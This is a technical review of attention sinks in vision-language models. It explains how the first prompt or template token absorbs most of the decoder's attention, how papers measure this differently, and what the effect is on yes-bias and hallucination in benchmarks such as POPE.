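# Attention to system-prompt and template tokens in vision-language models, and whether it does anything

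## What are system and template tokens, and what is an attention sink?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. An encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a small connecting network converts them into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model, called the decoder, then processes the image and text together and generates the answer. It works in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or vectors from the image.

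The decoder generates each token using attention, which mixes the earlier tokens in varying proportions. When the question is about a picture, many models give more than half of their attention not to the picture but to a few dozen tokens at the start of the prompt. These tokens are fixed text, the same for every picture and every question. Researchers disagree about what this attention does. Some consider it a harmless surplus, some think it serves a function in the model, and others blame it for hallucination (output that the image does not support), particularly a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows.

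### One prompt, token by token

Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, so its prompt is the one to know. The encoder works on a picture of 336 × 336 pixels and produces a grid of 24 × 24 patches, which makes 576 image tokens, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a ski slope and asks about a snowboard. The decoder receives this sequence:

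| Part of the prompt, in order | Tokens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| BOS token, a marker for the beginning of the sequence | 1 | system tokens |
| System message | about 30 | system tokens |
| "USER:" | a few | system tokens, and also template tokens |
| The image | 576 | image tokens |
| A line break and "Is there a snowboard in the image?" | about 10 | question |
| "ASSISTANT:" | a few | template tokens after the image |

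System tokens are all the tokens before the image. Template tokens are the fixed markers that a chat format adds, here the two role labels, and they can appear before or after the image. The system message is two stock sentences. The first describes "A chat between a curious human and an artificial intelligence assistant", and the second promises helpful, detailed and polite answers. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) count 35 system tokens in *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*, so the image occupies positions 36 to 611.

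That count depends on the software. Hugging Face maintains the standard library for open models, so many people follow the prompt format in its *LLaVa* documentation. That format has no system message and goes straight from "USER:" to the image. Two teams can therefore report results for the same model, LLaVA-1.5, using prompts that differ by about 30 system tokens.

Newer chat formats have more markers and less prose. In the format of Alibaba's Qwen models, each turn starts with a special token and the name of the role, and ends with another special token. Hugging Face lists the same style of turn markers for LLaVA-Interleave, a later relative of LLaVA-1.5. Qwen2-VL's usual prompt starts with a short system turn. The user's turn follows, with the image between a start-of-image and an end-of-image marker, and then the question. The prompt ends with the marker that closes the user's turn and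 the markers that open the assistant's. It has no BOS token, so its first token is the marker that opens the system turn. The closest Qwen equivalent of a result about LLaVA-1.5's BOS token is therefore a result about the first token.

Papers rarely divide the prompt this finely. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts tokens into system prompt, image, user instruction and output, with attention shares that add up to one. "ASSISTANT:" has no group of its own and presumably goes in with the instruction. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) defines the system part as everything before the image, including the BOS token. Both schemes group the first token with the rest of the system message, although the first token may do something quite different from the rest.

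### How attention works

In each layer, the decoder multiplies every token's current vector by three learned matrices. This gives the token a query, a key and a value. For a token at position *i* and a token at position *j*, no later than *i*:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The score *s* measures how well token *i*'s query matches token *j*'s key, scaled by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each vector. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The output *o* is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The layer multiplies *o* by one more matrix and adds the result to the vector that token *i* already had.

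Each layer runs this attention computation several times in parallel. Each parallel copy is called a head and has its own matrices. One head may attend mostly to the previous word while another spreads its attention over the image. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers of 32 heads, so every token has 1,024 separate sets of attention weights. The attention share of a token, or of a group of tokens, is the fraction of a query's attention that goes to it. Published shares are usually averages over heads, which can hide large differences between heads.

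Two properties of the formula matter for everything that follows.

The attention weights for each query sum to one. Because an exponential is never zero, every token in view gets some attention, and a head must distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. Lin and colleagues make this point about system tokens in particular. As a baseline, if all scores were equal in a prompt of about 630 tokens, the 35 system tokens would get 5.5% of the attention and the image 91%. For a single token to get as much attention as the whole image, its score must be about 6.4 higher than each image token's, because *e* to the power 6.4 is roughly 600. Taking attention away from one token either leaves the weights summing to less than one or requires some of the other weights to grow.

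The other property is the causal mask, the condition *j* ≤ *i* in the formulas, which lets a token take information only from itself and the tokens before it. The software sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. *What's in the Image?* (2024) points out that the question and the answer can therefore take information from the image tokens, but not the other way around.

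The causal mask restricts the tokens at the front most. The BOS token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is one in every head, and its key and value in each layer are the same for every prompt. As long as the system message stays fixed, the keys and values of the other system tokens are also the same for every image and question. Only the weight that later queries place on them can vary. "ASSISTANT:" comes after the image and the question, so it can attend to both. Its final colon is the last token of the prompt, and the decoder computes the first word of the answer from the vector at that position. In a yes/no task, the "yes" or "no" therefore comes directly from a template token. Calling system and template tokens "uninformative" as a group is misleading, because this last token has to contain information about the image, while the system tokens cannot.

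### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large attention share whatever the input, out of proportion to its content. The term comes from research on text-only language models. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) dealt with very long texts, where a model keeps only recent tokens in memory. Performance suffered when the opening tokens dropped out. Putting four of them back restored it, while one or two did not restore it fully. The models had apparently learned to use several opening tokens as sinks, which is one more reason to keep the first token apart from its neighbours. (Why sinks form at all is a separate matter, with several competing explanations.)

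In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a sink by the mismatch between the attention a token receives and what it contributes, not by high attention alone. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because an attention map shows only the attention. The survey's practical criterion therefore ignores contribution and counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all queries exceeds the average token's total by a large factor, such as 1,000. No token in LLaVA-1.5 could meet a threshold of 1,000. Each query's weights sum to one, so the average total is exactly one, and no token's total can exceed the number of queries, which is about 630. Any usable threshold has to take account of the length of the prompt.

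Vision-language models have two kinds of attention sink. A text sink is a text token, usually the first token of the prompt, and the decoder inherits it from the language model it was built from. A visual sink is an image token that acts as a sink. Su and colleagues find these on patches that contain little information.

### Hallucination, yes-bias and the POPE test

The best-studied hallucination is a false claim that some object is in the picture. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to measure it without parsing free-form captions. Every question has the form "Is there a … in the image?" The standard version uses 500 photographs from COCO, where annotators marked every instance of 80 kinds of object. Each photograph gets three questions about objects that are there and three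 about objects that are not.

The absent objects are chosen in three ways, each producing a split of 3,000 questions. The random split uses objects chosen at random. The popular split uses the most frequent objects in the whole collection. The adversarial split uses the objects that most often occur with those in the photograph, such as skis for a picture with a snowboard. The questions about present objects are the same in all three splits. Some later papers, including *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024), add images from two other datasets, for a total of 27,000 questions.

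The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). F1 is misleadingly high for a model that always answers "yes". If "yes" is the right answer to half the questions, such a model has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. The original LLaVA scored 66.98 on the adversarial split, and Li and colleagues found that it had answered "yes" 99.1% of the time.

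Yes-bias is the tendency to answer "yes" to yes/no questions more often than the images warrant. Chan and colleagues measure it as the difference between the yes-rate (the proportion of answers that are "yes") and the proportion of questions for which "yes" is correct. Both proportions have proved difficult to determine.

The measured yes-rate depends on how evaluation code extracts the model's answer. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined this by running LLaVA-1.5 on all three POPE splits. The model's vocabulary has separate entries for "yes", "Yes" and the same words with a space in front. After "ASSISTANT:" the model always produced the capitalised forms with the space. One shortcut instead compares the model's scores for lower-case "yes" and "no" without the space, which the model never produced in 9,000 questions. On the adversarial split, that shortcut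 gives a yes-rate of 76.0% and an F1 of 76.1, while reading the tokens the model produced gives 45.2% and 82.2. Jayakumar and Thilak could not establish whether any published result relies on the shortcut, but none of the six papers they surveyed states its method, and five of the six report adversarial improvements smaller than this 6-point F1 difference.

Even careful measurements differ. For the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial split, Chan and colleagues report a yes-rate of 57.9%, a clear lean towards "yes", while Jayakumar and Thilak report 45.2%, a lean towards "no". Jayakumar and Thilak ran the model at reduced numerical precision to fit a small graphics card, but it is unclear whether that explains the gap.

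POPE's labels also contain errors. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked all 500 photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% ambiguous, against 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. Once the errors are corrected and the ambiguous cases removed, "yes" is the right answer to about 43% of the questions, so a model that looks balanced on the original POPE in fact says "yes" slightly too often. Many of the models they tested now get over 90% right on both present and absent objects, which leaves little room to measure improvement. POPE is still widely used in this research, but a change of a point or two on it is weak evidence.

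### What it means for attention to have a function

Attention to system and template tokens is needed if removing it makes the model worse, idle if removing it changes nothing, and harmful if removing it makes the model better. Papers often conflate these cases. Chan and colleagues call attention "functionally redundant" if removing it either leaves performance intact or improves it, which covers both idle and harmful attention. The distinction matters for anyone trying to cure hallucination, because removing idle attention won't help.

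An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that image tokens can be needed, idle or harmful. On MME, a broad set of yes/no questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 scored 1,866 points with the image and 971 without it, so the model needed the image tokens. When the image was present for the first 16 layers and removed for the other 16, the score was 1,872, so the tokens were idle in the later layers. With a blank white picture in the first 16 layers, the score fell to 845, lower than with no picture at all, so those tokens were harmful. These findings apply to particular layers and a particular task, and may not hold for others.

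A large share of attention doesn't show that a token affects the answer. A token contributes its attention weight times its value, so a token with 80% of the attention adds almost nothing if its value is close to zero, while one with 1% may determine the answer if its value is large. Lin and colleagues give an example in which a method that discards image tokens with low attention removed the tokens for the bottle that the question depended on and kept those for an irrelevant cake. Attention to the image is an equally unreliable guide. In a probe of 3,000 POPE questions, Jayakumar and Thilak found that LLaVA-1.5 attended more to the image when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

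System tokens can affect a model's answers even though they have the same values for every picture. A layer that adds a constant vector can push every answer in the same direction, for instance towards "yes".

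## How much attention do these tokens receive, and in which layers?

In LLaVA-1.5, the few dozen system tokens receive 80% or more of the attention in most layers, and the 576 image tokens receive about 5%. In newer models, a single token near the start of the prompt receives roughly half of the attention. Papers agree on this overall pattern but differ on many details, mostly because they count different things.

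### The first measurements

In March 2024, Chen and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs from captioning, question-answering and reasoning tasks, and measured the attention from each generated token. Averaged over heads, the system prompt received 85% of the attention in the last 30 of the model's 32 layers. Per token, it received 472 times as much attention as the image in those layers, but only about twice as much in the first two.

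In May, Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on 400 questions from four benchmarks. In the middle and deep layers, 35 system tokens received 80% or more of the attention and 576 image tokens received 5%. That works out per token as:

$$\frac{80\%}{35} \approx 2.3\%, \qquad \frac{5\%}{576} \approx 0.009\%, \qquad \frac{80/35}{5/576} \approx 263$$

The system tokens get about 15 times as much attention as they would if attention were spread evenly over the prompt, and the image tokens get about one eighteenth as much.

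Ratios of 472 and 263 for the same model mostly reflect a small difference in the image's share of attention. If 35 system tokens hold 85% of the attention, a ratio of 472 means that the image holds about 3%, and raising that share to 5% would account for most of the drop to 263. When one side of a ratio is this small, total attention shares are a better guide.

### Where in the decoder it begins

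In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sink appears abruptly in the third layer. Wang, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *MINT*, asked the model about 500 COCO photographs and plotted the attention of the generated tokens layer by layer. Most of it went to the image in the first layer and to the question in the second. The system prompt dominated from the third layer onward.

Findings for the first two layers are less consistent than this sequence suggests. *When Language Overrules* (2025) reports that the image gets 82.5% of the attention in the first two layers of the same model, almost exactly the share it would get if attention were spread evenly over the paper's prompts. This is incompatible with a second layer that gives most of its attention to the question, because the image's two-layer average would then be below 75%. Chen and colleagues found a third pattern, in which generated tokens attend mainly to earlier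 generated tokens. Differences in tasks and answer lengths may be enough to explain the disagreement. The system prompt does not dominate attention this early in any of the three sets of results.

The third layer isn't a universal starting point either. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) studied 25 vision-language models and located the critical layer, where one early text token acquires the abnormally large internal values typical of a sink. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this is around the sixth of 36 layers. Ten of the models have image tokens that later become visual sinks. These tokens directed 5 to 33% of their attention to the text token before the critical layer and 51 to 79% after it, except in InternVL3.5-38B, where the share hardly changed (43% before, 39% after).

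Kimi-VL-A3B doesn't fit this pattern. *When Language Overrules* reports that text gets 71.5% of the model's attention in the first two layers and 54.7% in the middle two, so the imbalance is present from the start and then shrinks. These figures include all text, so they don't show whether an attention sink is responsible.

### Which token holds the share

Both 2024 papers group the system tokens together, so the 2.3% per token is an average that may not describe any of the 35. If the first token holds 70 of the 80 percentage points, the other 34 get about 0.3% each. That is still more than 30 times an image token's share, but far less than the 260 times implied by the average.

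There were early signs of this concentration. In deep layers, the attention maps of Chen and colleagues show a few strong vertical lines within the system prompt, meaning that the same few tokens receive attention from every generated token. *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (2024) found that the last text token of the prompt attends far more to the first five tokens than to the rest, increasingly so from the middle layers on. The pattern was nearly identical across 50 images. That paper uses norm-based attention, which multiplies each weight by the length of the vector passed on, so its scores don't convert into attention shares.

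Ngnawé and colleagues measured attention to individual tokens in individual heads, using a threshold of 30% of the attention to call a token dominant. In each of their 25 models, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, one text token at a fixed early position dominates in 49 to 98% of all layer-head combinations. No image token dominates in more than 1.4% of them.

The best current figures come from Zhang, Martin and colleagues' *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (October 2026). They used V\*, a visual-search benchmark that asks about small objects in large photographs. For each model, they measured the share of the question's attention that went to the text token receiving the most. The table gives the averages over the layers they examined.

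| Model | Underlying language model | Text sink | Share of the question's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | first token | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | first token | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | first token | 0.63 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | first token | 0.44 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | first token | 0.65 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | newline in the system prompt | 0.50 |
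| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | first token | 0.40 |

A single token thus gets between 40% and 65% of the attention. The imbalance per token is larger than any in the 2024 papers. Qwen3-VL-8B turns a V\* photograph into about 3,300 image tokens. Even if all the rest of the attention went to the image, the average image token would get 0.013%, and the sink would get over 4,000 times as much.

The underlying language model determines which token it is. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder, yet one has its sink on the third token of the prompt and the other on the first. "First token" is therefore a good default and not a rule. (Google's Gemma-4 models, most of whose layers can't reach that far back, give their text sink only 10 to 22%, and a later section takes them up.)

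An experiment with a different purpose supports these numbers. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) altered one layer so that the first token could attend to the whole prompt, which changed how later layers treated that token. In Qwen3-VL-8B, its share of attention fell by an average of 52 percentage points, so it must have averaged at least 52% before the change. This is consistent with the 57% in the table.

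Few studies measure attention to the first token separately from attention to the remaining text and to the image. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) does so for a robot-control model with a vision-language prompt. In the model's second layer, 78% of the attention went to the BOS token, 11% to all the language tokens together and 1% to the image. The BOS token got more attention than either the language tokens or the image in 12 of the 18 layers. A robot-control model is an imperfect proxy for a model that answers questions, but the split is consistent with all the results above.

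In the newer models, most of the attention attributed to the system prompt goes to one token. The same is probably true of LLaVA-1.5, although neither of the 2024 papers breaks down its figure (80% or 85%) by token. Such a figure is therefore not evidence that the model attends to the wording of its system message.

### Why published figures differ

Some differences come from how papers label tokens. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLaVA-Mini* that over 80% of the attention in the deeper layers of four LLaVA models goes to "instruction tokens", which include both the system prompt before the image and the user's question after it. They suggest that the instructions have by then absorbed the visual information. This could be true of the question, but the causal mask prevents the system prompt from absorbing anything from the image that follows it. Measurements by Lin and colleagues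 put most of the attention on the system prompt, so absorption would not explain most of the 80%.

Papers that compare "text" with "image" have a milder form of the problem. *Look on Demand* (2026) found that text gets more total attention than the image in most layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B, and called this a bias towards text. An attention sink on the first token would produce the same result even if the question received no attention.

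Other papers leave out the first token. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) sets attention to the BOS token to zero before reporting anything, and calls this common practice. This is a reasonable way to make an attention map readable, but it changes the numbers a great deal. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the first token receives 57% of the attention, which leaves 43% for all the others. If that 43% were rescaled to 100%, an image share of 10% would become 23%.

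A sink can also go unreported because of how a paper groups tokens. In *RAVE*, Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a system share of exactly zero for Qwen3-VL-4B, because that model has no default system prompt, and conclude that it avoids the concentration they see in Qwen2.5-VL. But a prompt without a system message still has a first token, the marker that opens the user's turn, and Zhang, Martin and colleagues found 54% of the question's attention on that token in Qwen3-VL-4B. The zero is therefore not evidence against a sink.

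The choice of queries also matters. Zhang, Martin and colleagues measure attention from the question, while the LLaVA-1.5 papers measure it from the answer. Wang and colleagues leave out the first generated token because no output precedes it, but for yes/no questions that token is usually the whole answer. Averages over 20-word descriptions may not hold for the single step that produces a "yes".

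Averaging also hides differences between heads. A mean share of 50% could come from heads that all give the sink half of their attention, or from a model in which half of the heads give it nearly everything and the others almost nothing. Ngnawé and colleagues report a range of 49 to 98% of layer-head combinations, which suggests that the mixture varies a lot between models. The mean also depends on which layers are included. Zhang, Martin and colleagues list the sink of Qwen3-VL-8B at 0.57 in one table and 0.74 in another, on the same benchmark. The lower figure is an average over the layers they examined, and the higher one presumably comes from the middle layer, where they identify the sink.

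The sink's total share of attention changes little with image length. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 0.54 instead of 0.57 on another benchmark, whose images take up about 12,200 tokens instead of 3,300. The ratio between the sink and the average image token is much more sensitive. If the image's token count nearly quadruples, this ratio nearly quadruples too, even if the sink and the image as a whole each keep the same share of attention. A ratio from LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576 image tokens, therefore can't be compared with one from a high-resolution model.

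Finally, the shares shift as the answer grows, because each new token takes part of a fixed total. Lin and colleagues saw attention move from the image to the generated text. *A-VL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tracked attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B over 100 longer image descriptions. The shares of the system tokens and the image declined gradually, while the share of the user's instruction dropped sharply, even though the instruction was often as long as the system prompt. Leng and colleagues show the image's share declining in two newer Qwen models, but only for single examples. In one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept a noticeable share on "You are a helpful assistant" while attention to the image faded, and it repeated itself until it hit the length limit, though one example can't show that the attention caused the failure.

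Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, state that attention to the first token remains stable during generation, although the measurements they present come from processing the prompt, before generation starts. Attention to the first token could remain stable while the system message's total share slowly declines, if the decline is in the rest of the message. Testing that would require tracking the first token separately from the other system-message tokens over a long answer.

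## Why does the attention settle on the first tokens of the prompt?

Each head must distribute all of its attention across the tokens, even when none is relevant. During training, one early token acquires a key that matches almost any query and a value that adds little, so it can absorb the surplus attention without changing the head's output much. A vision-language model inherits this token from its language model. Most of the evidence on how it forms therefore comes from text-only models, but two studies from late 2026 test the mechanism directly in vision-language models.

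### A head with nothing to read

Suppose a head links colour words to the objects they describe. If the head spread its weight evenly at a token with no colour word to find, it would add the average of all the values to the token's vector, which is mostly noise. A token *s* whose value is close to zero offers a way out. The head's output splits into two parts:

$$o_i = a_{is}\, v_s + (1 - a_{is}) \sum_{j \neq s} \tilde{a}_{ij}\, v_j$$

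Here ã stands for the attention weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. If the sink's value vector is near zero, the first term nearly vanishes, and attention to the sink just scales down the head's output. With 90% of its attention on the sink, the head contributes about a tenth of what it otherwise would, and the balance among the other tokens stays the same.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained a series of small text models (about 60 million parameters), changing one component at a time. They counted an attention head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In the standard model, 18% of heads had a sink. When they replaced the softmax with a function that weights each token independently, so the weights no longer had to sum to one, the figure fell to 0.4%. When they kept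 that function but made the weights sum to one again, 30% of heads had a sink. The sum-to-one rule is therefore at least part of the cause. A later section covers designs without this rule.

An experiment by Ngnawé and colleagues suggests what happens when the surplus attention has to go elsewhere. They blocked the image tokens that normally become visual sinks from attending to the text sink. The attention moved to other image tokens, whose values were 1.9 to 6.5 times as large as the text sink's. Those values overwrote what the blocked tokens held, and in nine of the ten models tested, 75 to 100% of the visual sinks failed to form. This fits the view in *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* that sinks keep the other tokens from mixing too much.

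A competing explanation is that the model stores information in the sink for later use. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that both explanations predict the same attention pattern. In a vision-language prompt, the text sink can't store anything about the image or the question, because both come after it. It could still pass on something constant, and tokens that come after the image could still store information for later use.

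### Why an early token

A sink is useful only to tokens that can attend to it, and every later token can attend to the first one. But that alone doesn't explain why the sink forms there. Gu and colleagues also trained models in which each token could attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. For tokens far into the text, the first visible token was then no longer the first token of the sequence, but a sink still formed only on the sequence's first token.

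Only the first token attends to nothing but itself, so its vector depends only on which token it is. A token that is the same in every text is an even better candidate for the attention sink. When Gu and colleagues put one fixed token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink moved to it. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports the same shift for a fixed token near the start, but when that token was placed about 16 or more tokens in, the first token became the sink again.

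This makes it less odd that some models have their sink on the third token of the prompt, because in a fixed chat header the third token is just as constant as the first, and nearly every other token can attend to it. However, when Gu and colleagues randomised the first two tokens of each training text, the sink moved to the second one, although neither token was constant. A token's constancy therefore can't fully explain where the sink forms.

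The model also learns the sink during training. In the standard training run, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and it failed to appear when the training data was too small. Once learned, it hardly depends on the text's content. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on strings of random tokens. Fine-tuning for chat also barely changes the share of heads with a sink (92.5% before and 92.9% after for Llama-2-7B), so a decoder already has its sink when developers connect it to an image encoder.

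### From a few huge numbers to a matching key

A massive activation is an entry in a token's vector that is thousands of times larger than the typical entry. The vector may have 4,096 entries, but only a few grow this large, always the same few in a given model. They grow in an early layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately after attention has mixed information between tokens. Ngnawé and colleagues describe a trigger direction for this block. When the incoming vector lines up with that direction, the block writes a huge number into one of those entries, where it stays until the last few layers.

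The first token's attention to itself drives its vector towards the trigger, which doesn't happen with ordinary image tokens. Ngnawé and colleagues fed artificial vectors into the first position of the language model and found that any sufficiently small vector set off the block, in every direction they tried, whether or not it corresponded to a word.

The next step depends on how current models order their operations. Before each attention computation, the model rescales every vector to a standard size, by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. Take a vector of 4,096 entries in which one is 1,000 and the rest are around 1. Its root mean square is about 15.7:

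$$\sqrt{\frac{1000^2 + 4095}{4096}} \approx 15.7$$

After the division, the huge entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.06. More than 99% of the vector's squared length is in that one entry, so multiplying the vector by the key matrix gives roughly 64 times one column of the matrix. The rest of the token's content has little effect on the key, which is therefore nearly constant. Training can shape that column to match a wide range of queries while making the corresponding column of the value matrix small.

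Measurements in Llama-3-8B are consistent with this. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key vector is shorter than average, which by itself would lower its attention scores. The token still gets the highest scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Its value vector is also short.

Researchers disagree about how much massive activations explain attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the massive activation, and attributes them to it rather than to the softmax. But in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace the link between the two to rescaling before attention. When they removed that design choice, massive activations and sinks no longer occurred together. In vision-language models, Zhang, Martin and colleagues found visual sinks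 in Gemma-4 whose vectors were within a factor of two of the typical length.

These findings can be reconciled. The softmax explains why a head benefits from a sink, and most current models produce one through a massive activation, although there are other ways to produce the same key.

### The sink as a bias

If the sink only absorbs attention, a key that doesn't come from any token should work as well. Gu and colleagues gave each head in their small models one extra learned key, with a value fixed at zero. The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any head. The massive activations disappeared, and the model predicted text as well as before (a loss of 3.72, compared with 3.73 without the extra key).

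They then gave the extra key a fixed nonzero value and made it progressively larger. With the largest version of one such value, only 1.5% of heads still used the extra key and 26% had gone back to the first token. Attention to the extra key now added something that the rest of the model would have had to cancel, so the model learned to put that attention where it had less effect. This is the clearest evidence that a low-impact value is part of what makes a sink. In that sense the sink acts like a bias, a constant term that is part of the model's weights rather than its input.

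These were small models trained for the purpose, and a near-zero value isn't the same as a value that carries nothing. (The next section examines what the sink's value passes on.)

### Moving the sink in vision-language models

If the key attracts attention, copying it to another token should make that token attract attention too. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested this on four vision-language models in *Beyond the Sink Token*. They blocked attention to the original sink and chose another template token before the image as the recipient. They gave it the sink's key, the sink's value, both or neither, and kept whatever they didn't replace as it was originally. Then they measured how much attention the last token of the prompt paid to the recipient, averaged over heads and the last third of the layers. The table shows this share in percent, on 240 questions from MMStar and then 240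 from CV-Bench.

| Model | Nothing copied | Value copied | Key copied | Both copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 42.3 / 46.6 | 49.8 / 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.07 | 76.4 / 77.3 | 43.5 / 43.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 15.0 / 16.1 | 46.4 / 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 3.0 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 26.2 |

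Copying the key raised attention in every model, while copying the value alone had almost no effect. The effect of copying the key was weakest in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the recipient's share of attention rose from about 0.02% in the unaltered model to only 3.0% and 5.1%.

The last column shows that the value matters indirectly. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the recipient took 26% of the attention when it had both the sink's key and its value. A likely reason the value matters is that, without it, later tokens absorb much of the recipient's ordinary value, which changes their own queries in the layers that follow. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the sink's key on a token with an ordinary value, its accuracy fell by 35 points on MMStar and 41 on CV-Bench. When the value was copied as well, accuracy stayed within about a point of normal. The recipient also received a different amount of attention in the two conditions,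 so the value may not account for the entire gap. Still, the result fits the idea that attending to a sink must not disrupt later tokens.

Zhu and colleagues also tried blocking the sink and leaving the recipient free to change. The recipient became a sink on its own, with 50 to 52% of the attention in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 42% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 26% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In LLaVA-OneVision, the blocked sink is the first token, so the second token can attend only to itself, as the first token normally does. This may be why a replacement forms so readily. In Gemma-3-4B, the recipient got almost no attention. In the other three models, the sink role clearly isn't tied to one token, so an experiment that blocks the sink may simply move it.

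A gentler experiment leaves the sink alone. Any key can be split into a part that lies along the direction of the sink's key and a part at right angles to it:

$$k_j = k_j^{\perp} + (k_j \cdot u)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{k_s}{\lVert k_s \rVert}$$

The number in brackets is positive if the token's key leans towards the sink's and negative if it leans away. Zhu and colleagues rescaled this part in one image token at a time, in every layer from the one where the sink emerges onward. When the number was positive, doubling this part multiplied the attention to that token by 3 to 10, depending on the model, and removing it cut the attention to 0.7–3.3% of its normal level. When the number was negative, doubling this part cut the attention to 2–13% of its normal level. Changes of the same size in a random direction had much weaker effects, at most 1.8-fold. So the direction of the sink's key also affects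 how attention is divided among image tokens. A later section describes an editing method based on this.

However, a key could attract more attention than the sink's does. Pushing a token's key towards the average query raised the attention that token received by 15 to 64 times, a larger increase than doubling the key's sink-aligned part produced.

In LLaVA-1.5, 96% of the image keys point away from the sink's key, compared with 7 to 47% in the other eight models examined. A LLaVA-1.5 query that matches the sink therefore tends to give image tokens lower scores. This effect is not specific to the image, since 96% of the text keys also point away from the sink's key.

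Zhang, Martin and colleagues found the same direction by asking what turns an image token into a visual sink. They compared six possible signs in ten models, seven of which had substantial visual sinks. The angle between an image token's key and the text sink's key, measured after subtracting the average image key, identified the visual sinks almost perfectly in all seven. Earlier work identified sinks by the length of the token's vector, but this method failed in the Gemma-4 models.

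They then tested whether this alignment is the cause, using 20 images and four models. They chose eight random image tokens that had been getting practically none of the attention within the image, and replaced their keys with the text sink's key at one late layer. The eight tokens then received 91 to 97% of that attention. A random key of the same length gave them at most 9% in three of the models. In the fourth, Pixtral-12B, it gave them 64%, because Pixtral's image keys as a group point away from the text sink and a random key stands out by not doing so. After they corrected for this offset, the random key gave the tokens 1%.

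These percentages are shares of attention within the image; the text sink may still hold the largest share across the whole prompt. In the reverse experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the sink direction from the visual sinks' keys throughout the model. The text sink's share of attention from the question tokens rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while attention to the object asked about stayed about the same. The visual sinks had therefore been holding attention that would otherwise have gone to the text sink.

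### What the language model decides

The strongest evidence that sinks come from the language model is a comparison of two InternVL models that share a vision encoder. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that, in the layer where visual sinks are strongest, the sinks receive 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B, which uses Qwen2.5, and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which uses Qwen3. The two releases were also trained differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

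The position of the text sink points the same way. Zhu and colleagues found it on the same newline in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as in InternVL3-8B. The two have different vision encoders, but both use a Qwen2.5 language model. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B has its sink on the first token, so the position can differ between sizes of one language model family. (The two studies disagree about Qwen3-VL-4B. Zhang, Martin and colleagues place the sink on the first token and Zhu and colleagues on the second, the word "user". They used different prompts, and one measured attention from the question and the other from the answer, which may be enough to explain it.)

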